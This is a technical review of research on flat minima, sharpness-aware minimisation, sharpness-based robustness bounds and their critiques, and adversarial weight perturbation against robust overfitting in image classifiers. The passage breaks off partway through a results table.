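The most direct evidence that SAM can end at sharper minima comes from *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026). They trained networks with ordinary SGD, weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) or data augmentation, each with and without SAM, and repeated each of these six conditions ten times. Matched runs used the same initial weights and data order.

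Their main figure plots 240 minima each for ResNet-18 and VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10. Each set covers the six conditions, two batch sizes and two learning rates, with ten runs of each combination. The following averages are for ResNet-18 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Calibration error measures how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy. Higher values in the last two columns mean a sharper minimum.

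| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
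| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Compared with plain SGD, SAM alone more than tripled the Fisher–Rao norm and doubled relative sharpness, while accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points. The direction was the same for both architectures at every batch size and learning rate in the figure, with SAM alone producing networks that were sharper by both measures and more accurate.

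Weight decay nearly doubled both measures here but hardly changed accuracy, so a sharper minimum does not by itself indicate a better network. *Flatness is a False Friend* had argued that penalising weight size should increase curvature.

There were exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet, where the networks started from pretrained weights, SAM lowered ResNet-18's Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 and raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a very small radius of 0.0025 also produced a flatter and slightly more accurate network. In other cases, SAM made the minimum sharper and lowered accuracy. A vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.0% to 60.0%, and VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.5% to 56.1%.

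The comparison also depends on the baseline. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested each condition against plain SGD, not augmentation with SAM against augmentation alone, and they used one-sided tests that could detect only increases in sharpness. At the higher learning rate of 0.01, adding SAM to augmentation made ResNet-18 flatter by every measure they used, at both batch sizes. With batches of 128, the Fisher–Rao norm fell from 2.09 to 1.01 and relative sharpness from 2,865 to 2,354, while accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.3%. These networks are the closest in clean accuracy to the ones Zhang and colleagues attacked, which reached about 95%, so SAM may have made Zhang and colleagues' networks flatter too.

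Within each setting, the best network was sharper than the SGD baseline, but Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that pooling the settings can reverse this pattern. With plain SGD, moving to the higher learning rate and smaller batch cut the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.032 to 0.003 and raised accuracy from 72.0% to 85.0%, so the flatter network was more accurate.

### Sharp minima or unfinished training?

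Some of the largest sharpness values probably come from networks that had not finished fitting their training data, because the Fisher–Rao norm is built from gradients, which are still large away from a minimum. The plain and SAM-trained ResNet-18 networks in the table reached 100% training accuracy (test accuracy plus the reported gap between training and test accuracy). Training accuracy was 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM.

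The effect is stronger at large radii. At ρ = 0.25, the Fisher–Rao norm was 8.7 and training accuracy was 93%. At ρ = 0.5, the norm was 14.8, over 400 times the SGD value, but the network classified only about 64% of its training images correctly. Because the network fitted its training data so poorly, its high norm is weak evidence about the shape of a minimum.

Training accuracy was 100% at ρ = 0.05, so incomplete fitting cannot explain the smaller rise in sharpness there. The network's confidence might explain it because, unlike Andriushchenko and colleagues, Mason-Williams and colleagues did not normalise the scores. If SAM left the network less confident on its training images, the minimum would look sharper for that reason alone.

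Another experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues has a related problem. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised, then measured sharpness using the original labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 with no random labels to 283 when all were random. But a network that has memorised wrong labels has a high loss on the right ones, so its weights are far from a minimum of the loss used to measure sharpness. Relative sharpness, which under cross-entropy depends on the network's scores and not on the labels, rose only from 33.7 to 47.1.

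Their clearest evidence that sharpness can come from the task itself is an experiment with two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the trained networks became sharper by both measures, although every network classified all the test points correctly. Closer circles also make an attack easier. If the outer circle has a radius of 1 and the inner one 0.9, even the best boundary, halfway between them, is only 0.05 from every point. Sharpness and vulnerability increased together because the data changed, so the experiment does not show that a flatter network would be more robust on the same data.

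### Does a flatter minimum mean a better network?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy, as we would expect if flatness explained SAM's benefits. They searched for the worst weight change using Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, applied to the weights instead of the input.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and flatter networks were no better and sometimes worse. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained with text captions, the flatter ones consistently made more errors on sketches, renditions and other unusual images. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

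They then trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, some with SAM, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks tended to be more accurate, but across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores. Adaptive sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, which sometimes helps accuracy and sometimes harms it.

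They also show, in a simple model, that two reasonable measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders. The model is linear, but each coefficient βⱼ is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling and data, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βⱼ|, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βⱼ|. For example, the coefficients (2, 2, 2) have a sum of 6 and a largest value of 2, while (4, 0, 0) have a sum of 4 and a largest value of 4. So (4, 0, 0) is flatter on average, but (2, 2, 2) is flatter in the worst case.

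Only the average-case measure ranks these two networks correctly for an ℓ∞ attack. An attack with a budget of 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.1 times the sum of the entries, which is 0.6 for (2, 2, 2) and 0.4 for (4, 0, 0). In this model, the worst-case measure rates the more vulnerable network as flatter, even though it sounds closer to adversarial robustness.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that SAM's success can depend on more than how flat its solution is. Their inputs are lists of values that are each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks using SAM with one example per batch, the version that lowers the trace. Small differences in the architecture changed the outcome:

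| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With bias terms, a network can use one hidden unit for each training example and output zero for everything else. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network can be as flat as any exact fit, even though it has learned nothing about the rule. With 30 input values and 100 training examples, it would be right on 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs, while another equally flat network is right on all of them.

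With layer normalisation, some of the flattest minima generalise and others do not, but SAM found one that does. Something other than the trace must have led SAM to that minimum, and Wen and colleagues do not identify what. The rescaling argument does not weaken this result, because they compared the flattest minima over all possible weights, including every rescaled version of each function.

### Flatness at SAM's own radius

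If SAM improves networks whose minima are no flatter, flatness cannot fully explain its benefits. The same reasoning applies to robustness, but the support is less direct because Mason-Williams and colleagues tested their networks on average-case corruptions, such as noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression, rather than adversarial attacks. Their results show that better accuracy on corrupted images does not require a flatter minimum by their measures. Testing whether the same holds for accuracy under attack would require measuring both flatness and that accuracy on the same networks.

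A defender of the flatness explanation can reply that these studies measured the wrong kind of flatness. SAM lowers the worst loss within a radius ρ of the weights, while curvature describes only the immediate surroundings of a minimum. Suppose that one valley has a curvature of 100 up to a distance of 0.01 from its lowest point and is level beyond that, while another has a curvature of 10 throughout. At SAM's usual radius of 0.05, the loss is 0.005 above the minimum in the first valley and 0.0125 above it in the second. The first valley is therefore ten times sharper by curvature but does better on SAM's objective.

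Mason-Williams and colleagues similarly reconcile their results with SAM's objective by suggesting that SAM makes a network stable in the important directions near its weights, even if the minimum is sharp by broader measures. Their third measure, SAM-sharpness, also rose when they added SAM to plain SGD. But it averages the change in loss over 100 nearby points, so it does not measure the worst loss. They also give the distance to those points as 0.005ρ, where ρ is the radius SAM uses in training.

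The reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation less informative. Foret and colleagues designed SAM to lower both the loss and its sharpness within that radius. Finding that it does so would show that the training worked, but not why the network became more accurate or robust.

Flatness at a fixed radius also protects against smaller input changes as ‖W₁‖ grows. If training raised ‖W₁‖ from 2 to 3 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the largest input change that SAM's usual radius covers would fall from 0.69 to 0.46, below the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5.

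## Does a flat minimum guarantee robustness?

A flat minimum does not guarantee robustness. Flatness can limit how fast the loss rises near an input, but it does not show how far that input is from one the network gets wrong. The loss can also become flatter just because the network grows more confident, even if none of its decisions change.

The most detailed analysis is *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, by Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025). They used relative sharpness, a last-layer measure of flatness, to derive a bound on the damage an attack can do, and tested how far the protection reaches. Opazo showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) that the bound is wrong as stated, though part of it can be saved.

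### What relative sharpness measures

Walter and colleagues split a network into two parts. The feature extractor φ, which is every layer before the last, turns an image into a list of m numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix W, which has one row of weights per class, to give a score for each class. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities ŷ.

Relative sharpness, κ, is the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights, multiplied by the sum of the squares of those weights. Under cross-entropy, it has a simple formula for a single image:

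$$\kappa = \|W\|^2 \;\times\; \|\phi(x)\|^2 \;\times\; \sum_{j}\hat y_j\,(1-\hat y_j)$$

The last factor comes from differentiating the loss twice with respect to each class's score. The feature size appears because each weight affects a score in proportion to the feature it multiplies.

In a hypothetical network with two features and two classes, A and B, the score for A is the first feature and the score for B is the second. The weight rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so ‖W‖² is 2. An image of class A has features (5, 1).

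- The score gap is 4, so class A gets a probability of 98.2%.
- The confidence factor is 2 × 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.035.
- The squared feature size is 25 + 1 = 26.
- Relative sharpness is 2 × 26 × 0.035, or 1.84.

Multiplying the last layer by 10 and dividing all the features by 10 leaves κ unchanged, so κ avoids the main problem that layer rescaling causes for raw curvature. But rescaling individual neurons can still change this simplified measure, as Walter and colleagues note in an earlier version of the work, *The Uncanny Valley* (2024).

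The formula for the confidence factor κ does not include the correct label. A network that gives class B a probability of 98.2% has the same κ as one that gives class A that probability, so κ does not show whether a confident prediction is right.

Walter and colleagues measure only the last layer because, in a ReLU network, the curvature of the loss starts there and passes backwards through the earlier layers. If the curvature is zero at the last layer, it is zero in every layer. They exclude transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature. They also estimated relative sharpness in five successive layers of a wide residual network during an attack, and it rose and fell similarly in each.

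### Robustness as a limit on the loss

An attack normally succeeds when it changes the predicted label, but flatness is a property of the loss. Walter and colleagues therefore define robustness by how much the loss can rise. They call a network robust at an image x, for a distance δ and a tolerance τ, if no input within ℓ₂ distance δ of x has a loss more than τ above the loss at x.

This definition can conflict with the usual one in either direction. If an attack cuts the right label's probability from 99% to 60%, the loss rises by 0.50 but the predicted label stays the same. An attack that leaves the right label with 40% and gives a wrong one 60% makes the network wrong, although the loss is only 0.92.

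Walter and colleagues suggest a tolerance above ln K, where K is the number of classes, to recover the usual definition. A loss above ln K means that the label has changed, because the right label's probability is then below 1/K. But the label can also change at a loss below ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes, as the 40% example shows. To rule out every change of label, the loss must stay below ln 2, or 0.69, which keeps the right label's probability above one half.

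### From a changed image to changed weights

A change to the input has the same effect as some change to the first layer's weights, and Ma and Ying base their inequality on this. Walter and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer, replacing a change to that layer's input with a change to its weights.

An attack moves the features from φ(x) to φ(ξ), where ξ is the altered image. The difference between the two is an arrow of some length and direction, and any arrow is a rotated and rescaled copy of φ(x). It can therefore be written as aAφ(x), where A is a rotation and a is the length of the change relative to the length of φ(x). The scores become

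$$W\phi(\xi) = W\big(\phi(x) + aA\phi(x)\big) = (W + aWA)\,\phi(x)$$

So the attack has the same effect as adding aWA, which is a times the size of W, to the last layer's weights. If the attack moves the features φ(x) from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the shift has length 0.5 and φ(x) has length 5, so a is 0.1 and the matching weight change is 10% of the size of W.

The size of a depends on how far an attack can move the features. Walter and colleagues assume that φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the features by at most L times that distance. If φ(x) has length at least r, then a is at most Lδ/r. The guarantee depends heavily on the Lipschitz assumption, because a network with a flat last layer and a large L can have features that change greatly when a few pixels change.

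### The bound on the loss

The last step is to expand the loss in powers of a. The first-order term contains the slope of the loss, the second-order term contains κ, and a remainder covers the rest. Walter and colleagues assume that the weights are at a minimum, where they take the slope to be zero. For inputs of length at most 1, this gives

$$L(\xi) - L(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{K m L^6\,\delta^3}{24\,r^3}$$

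where L(ξ) and L(x) are the losses on the two images and the plain L is the Lipschitz constant. A flatter network has a smaller first term, so the loss can rise less for the same change.

Even on its own terms, the guarantee is limited. Perfect flatness removes only the first term, and the second still restricts the safe distance to

$$\delta = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{K m}\right)^{1/3}$$

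With ten classes, 512 features, r = 10, L = 100 and a tolerance of 0.5, the safe distance is 0.00013. Dividing CIFAR-10 images by 55.4 keeps their length to at most 1 and reduces the usual ℓ₂ budget from 0.5 to 0.009. A perfectly flat last layer would therefore give a safe distance about 68 times smaller than the rescaled budget. Halving L would quadruple that distance, but no further flattening could increase it. Walter and colleagues say that they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

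Their general formula for the safe distance, which covers networks that are not perfectly flat, should not be used because its derivation mistakenly inverts a ratio when solving the cubic equation. The distance has to be calculated from the inequality itself.

### Scaling the last layer

To test whether flatter networks have a more stable loss, Walter and colleagues changed a trained network's flatness without retraining it, by scaling the last layer's weights. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 small PGD steps, up to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.025, a twentieth of the usual budget. The network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly. They then measured the loss of networks scaled by factors from 0.25 to 50 on the same sequences of altered images.

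Larger factors made the loss rise less over the attack, and the rise approached zero for the largest. Each image sat in a basin, a region where the loss hardly changed. In one example with s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply.

The two-feature network behaves in the same way. Its image starts at (5, 1), and an attack that moves straight towards the other class crosses the boundary at (3, 3):

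| Scale s | Relative sharpness at (5, 1) | Rise in loss at (3.5, 2.5), before the boundary | Rise in loss at (2.5, 3.5), past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| 10 | less than 10⁻¹³ | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 50.0 |

The boundary is 2.83 from the image in every row, because scaling up the scores doesn't move it. Scaling flattens the loss on the correct side, so the basin extends closer to the boundary, and makes the loss climb more steeply on the wrong side.

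The first row also shows that reducing the weights does not always make a network sharper, contrary to what Walter and colleagues suggest. At s = 0.25, relative sharpness falls because the confidence factor is 11 times larger but the squared weights are 16 times smaller. With two classes, relative sharpness is highest at a score gap of about 2.4 and falls on either side. Walter and colleagues' claim holds for images that the network classifies with high confidence, which are probably most of the training images.

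In the original, unscaled network, images with lower relative sharpness had wider basins. This correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100, but it is weak evidence that flatness causes the wider basins. All the images share the same last-layer weights, so relative sharpness can differ between them only through the network's confidence and the size of the features. Images with a large score gap are likely to be both flatter and further from the boundary.

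A comparison with adversarial training distinguishes flatness from robustness more clearly. Walter and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and repeated the test with attacks up to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5. They report basins about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's. Yet the much more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper, with a Hessian trace of about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary one. They attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

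### The flat region on the wrong side

Walter and colleagues next tracked relative sharpness during a stronger attack of ten PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked within the first few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. They call the flat region where the attack ends the "uncanny valley". The same pattern appeared in all four convolutional architectures they tried. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in flat ones.

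The formula for κ explains this. As the attack moves the features of the two-feature network from one class to the other, the values are:

| Features | Probability of the right label | Loss | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 98.2% | 0.02 | 1.84 |
| (3, 3) | 50% | 0.69 | 18 |
| (1, 5) | 1.8% | 4.02 | 1.84 |

Sharpness peaks at the decision boundary, where the network's prediction is least certain, and falls again once the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class. An altered image can therefore sit in a flat region and have many neighbours that the network also misclassifies.

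Adversarial training moves this flat region further away but does not remove it. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter and colleagues trained wide residual networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. With 20 steps at 12/255, attacks on the networks trained above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout. With 50 steps at 24/255, attacks reached flat regions in these networks too. The paper also tested attacks that add text to a prompt to make a language model comply with a harmful request, using Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. On average, Vicuna's loss surface became sharper and then flatter, while Llama 2's stayed comparatively sharp. Text attacks are weaker, partly because an attacker must swap whole tokens and cannot make arbitrarily small changes.

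The flatness of successful attacks suggests a way to detect them. A simple threshold on relative sharpness separated clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. But the test was preliminary, and the attacker was not trying to avoid detection. An attack passes through every level of confidence between the boundary and the flat region, so an attacker who knew about the threshold could stop where the altered image's sharpness looked normal.

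### More confidence without more robustness

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number changes none of its decisions. Scaling up the last layer's weights, and its bias term if it has one, by the same factor multiplies the scores in this way. Robust accuracy in the usual sense therefore cannot change, while relative sharpness can fall almost to zero.

Walter and colleagues' own results confirm this. They scaled the last layer of a ResNet-18 by a factor s of up to 100 and attacked each version with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, the same as the clean accuracy. But the scaled networks still misclassified every adversarial example made at s = 1. Scaling had left the network as vulnerable as before but stopped PGD from finding the adversarial examples.

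This is the rounding failure described earlier, in which very large scores make PGD's gradient zero. Scaling the last layer would not disable the scale-independent loss that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack.

Relative sharpness shares this weakness with adaptive sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm. Multiplying the curvature by a higher power of the weight size would not fix it, because the curvature shrinks exponentially as the scores of correctly classified images grow. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) independently objects that relative flatness changes with confidence and scaling. Harwani studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it learns to generalise, and finds that SAM can make a network much flatter while it continues to memorise.

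Walter and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, arguing that a useful measure would have to separate the sensitivity of the feature extractor from the confidence of the last layer. The 2026 conference version describes the protection that flatness provides as local but not global.

### The missing first-order term

Opazo criticises the local guarantee itself. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual images must cancel out, but they need not each be zero. Walter and colleagues drop the slope term from their expansion of the loss for one image because the network is at a minimum. Opazo constructed a case with three training examples, at an exact minimum of the average loss, in which the loss rises by more than 210 times the bound.

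A dataset of three examples shows how this can happen. All three have the single feature x = 1, but two are labelled A and one is labelled B. The feature extractor leaves x unchanged, so L and r are both 1. The average loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 2/3, for instance with weights of 0.347 for A and −0.347 for B.

- For each example labelled A, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is −1/3. For the one labelled B, it is +2/3. The three add up to zero.
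- The squared weights sum to 0.240 and the confidence factor is 4/9, so κ is 0.107.
- If an attacker moves an example labelled A from 1 to 0.99, Walter and colleagues' bound allows the loss to rise by at most 0.0000054.
- The loss actually rises by 0.0023, which is more than 400 times the bound.

The ratio grows as the change shrinks, because the missing term is proportional to δ while the bound is proportional to δ² or less. At a change of 0.001, the ratio is over 4,000.

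The error can also produce a false guarantee about labels. The loss on an example labelled A is 0.405, so it can rise by 0.288 before it reaches ln 2. According to the bound, this requires a change in x of at least 1.32. But the label flips as soon as x falls below zero, a change of just over 1.

Fitting the training data better does not solve the problem under cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a probability of 99%. The slope and the curvature are both small because both contain the remaining 1% error as a factor. For a 1% change in the features towards the other class, the first-order term is still about 44 times the second-order one. Under the squared loss, the slopes are zero at an exact fit but the curvature remains, which is why Ma and Ying could use curvature alone.

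The remainder in the 2025 version also lacks a factor for the cube of the weight size, which the third-order term needs because the matching weight change is aWA. With weights of 25 and −25 and x = 1, the slope and κ are both practically zero. The bound then allows the loss to rise by 0.083 for a change of 1 in x, but the loss rises by 0.69. Restoring the first-order term would not correct this.

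Opazo's criticism cites the conference version, and *The Uncanny Valley* contains the same bound. Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a corrected bound.

### Adding one vector to every class

Opazo's other objection is that relative sharpness can change when the network's outputs do not. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores for an image by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so every probability stays the same. But the sum of the squared weights changes, so κ changes too. For example, adding (10, 10) to both rows of W in the two-feature network gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 442 and κ from 1.84 to 406.

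Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity and gives the smallest κ that any such shift can produce. Trained networks are often already close to this centred value. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo found that κ was initially 10% to 12% above it, and that weight decay brought κ towards it during training. Some programs instead fix one class's weights at zero, which doubled κ on average in the same networks.

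The ambiguity becomes more serious if κ is part of the training objective. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical outputs, one with centred weights and one with a deliberately large shift, and trained each for one step on an objective that included κ. In all five pairs of CIFAR-10 ResNets, some predicted probabilities then differed by at least 0.99. With centred κ, the differences were below 10⁻¹². It is therefore better to centre the weights before training for relative flatness, although the confidence problem would remain.

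### What a valid guarantee needs

Opazo repairs the bound by keeping the first-order term. The repaired version holds for feature changes of any size and does not depend on the average row. A bound with these properties follows from the fact that the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is never more than 1/2 in any direction. If an attack moves the features by a distance d, then

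$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \|W^{\top}(\hat y - y)\|\,d \;+\; \tfrac14\,\|W_c\|^2 d^2$$

Here y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, W_c is W with its average row subtracted, and ‖W_c‖ is the spectral norm of W_c. The first term is the missing slope. For the three-example dataset and a change of 0.01, the bound is 0.002317 and the true rise is 0.002316. The bound guarantees that the label stays the same for changes up to 0.99, just under the true distance of 1.

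Opazo applied the repaired certificate to the learned features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets. The test covered changes to the features, not attacks on the pixels, so it does not measure robust accuracy. We have to divide a safe distance in the features by the Lipschitz constant L to get a safe distance in the input. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. Walter and colleagues note that global estimates of L are usually too loose to be useful and that accurate local estimates take too much computation.

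Relative sharpness does not appear in this bound, because the curvature at one image cannot limit the curvature elsewhere. In the two-feature network, the bound guarantees that the label stays the same for feature changes up to 1.59, while the label actually changes at 2.83. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes the network flatter, with κ almost zero, but reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.17, because larger weights allow the loss to rise more steeply once the features leave the basin.

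Certifying that the label won't change does not require the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the label cannot change if the correct class's score stays above every other score for every perturbation within the budget. In the two-feature network, the gap between the scores is 4 and shrinks by at most √2 per unit of feature change, so the label is safe for changes smaller than 4/√2, or about 2.83. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Rescaling the last layer does not alter it, because multiplying that layer by 10 multiplies both the gap and its rate of change by 10.

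## What is gained by perturbing inputs and weights together?

Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs makes adversarially trained networks modestly more robust. The standard method is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.5 to 3 percentage points and adds about 8% to the training time. Its main purpose is to reduce robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones.

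### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new data usually improves, or at least does not fall much, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reached 56.8% robust accuracy shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, further training cut robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

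*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the paper that introduced AWP, gives a similar example. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images but only 43% on test images. In standard training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy is below 10 points.

Robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found none when the budget was small, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it milder at 2/255 than at larger budgets.

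The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose that epoch. Their 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the epoch with the test images.

Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of some newer methods, including TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's predictions. With the same architecture and under the same attack, early-stopped adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES. A fair test of AWP therefore needs an early-stopped baseline.

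### How AWP works

AWP puts SAM's search over weights around the search over inputs in adversarial training:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(w+v;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here w_l is the weights of layer l, v_l is the change to them, and γ limits the size of that change relative to the size of the layer. Each training step works as follows:

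1. Use ten PGD steps to build an adversarial version of every image in the batch, at the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on these images with respect to the weights, and move each layer uphill by γ times the length of its weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights, using the same adversarial images.
4. Undo the move and take an ordinary downhill step from w, using the gradient from step 3.

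With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 20 moves by 0.1. Across all layers, the weight perturbation has norm γ‖w‖, so it matches SAM's usual radius of 0.05 when the whole network's weights have norm 10.

If the input budget is zero, step 1 leaves the images unchanged and AWP becomes SAM with a relative radius for each layer. Because the radius is relative, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change the perturbation's effect, whereas it can with SAM's fixed radius.

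AWP adds relatively little training time because adversarial training already computes many gradients per update. Ten-step adversarial training needs 11 gradient computations per update, and AWP adds one, or about 9%. Measured training time rose by about 8%. Taking five or ten steps to find the weight perturbation gave almost the same robustness as taking one, and recomputing the adversarial images at the perturbed weights helped only slightly.

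### The PAC-Bayes argument

A pattern in the weight loss landscape motivated AWP. The AWP paper plots the robust loss as the weights move in a random direction, with a new attack at every point. The curve stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. Earlier studies missed this pattern because they reused attacks built for the original weights, which underestimated the loss at the perturbed weights.

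A PAC-Bayes bound offers a reason why flatness might limit the gap. Such bounds describe the average performance of a network whose weights contain random noise. Let R(w) be the robust error on n training images, R_new(w) the expected robust error on new images, and u Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − q,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R_{\text{new}}(w+u)]\le R(w)+\big(\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]-R(w)\big)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/q)}{n}}$$

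The term in large brackets measures sharpness, as the average rise in robust training error when noise disturbs the weights. KL measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a distribution chosen before training. AWP aims to reduce the sharpness term by training against the worst weight change instead of the average one. (The AWP paper prints the last term without dividing the logarithm by n. In that form, the bound would always exceed 1 and say nothing about an error rate.)

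Reducing the sharpness term limits only the gap between training and test robustness. A network that gives every image the same label has no gap on a balanced ten-class dataset, but its accuracy is 10%. In the AWP paper's comparison of five training methods, early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because its robust accuracy on training images was only about 60%.

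The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything in practice. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation α‖w‖, the KL divergence is 1/(2α²). With 50,000 training images, the last term falls below 1 only if α is at least about 0.013. In an 18-layer network with roughly 11 million weights, the noise vector would then be about 42 times as long as the weight vector. The case for AWP therefore depends on experiments.

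### Gains over early stopping

The AWP paper reports results for 18-layer networks trained for 200 epochs and tested with 20-step PGD. The "best" columns give the highest accuracy at any epoch, which early stopping aims for. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, last | With AWP, best | With AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
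| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 128/255 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| SVHN, ℓ₂ 128/255 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, AWP raised robust accuracy at the last epoch by 10.3 points, but early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 of those. Comparing the best checkpoints with and without AWP gives a gain of 2.6 points, which is a better estimate of what AWP adds for someone who already stops early.

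AWP also lowered the best CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0% under the ℓ∞ budget. Under the ℓ₂ budget, clean accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.2%.

The AWP paper compared AWP with other ways of limiting overfitting, including penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images. Only AWP beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues had also found that the other methods did not.

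### Gains under AutoAttack

The gains persist under AutoAttack. For the following tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AWP paper used wide residual networks and added AWP to five training methods:

| Training method | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
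| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
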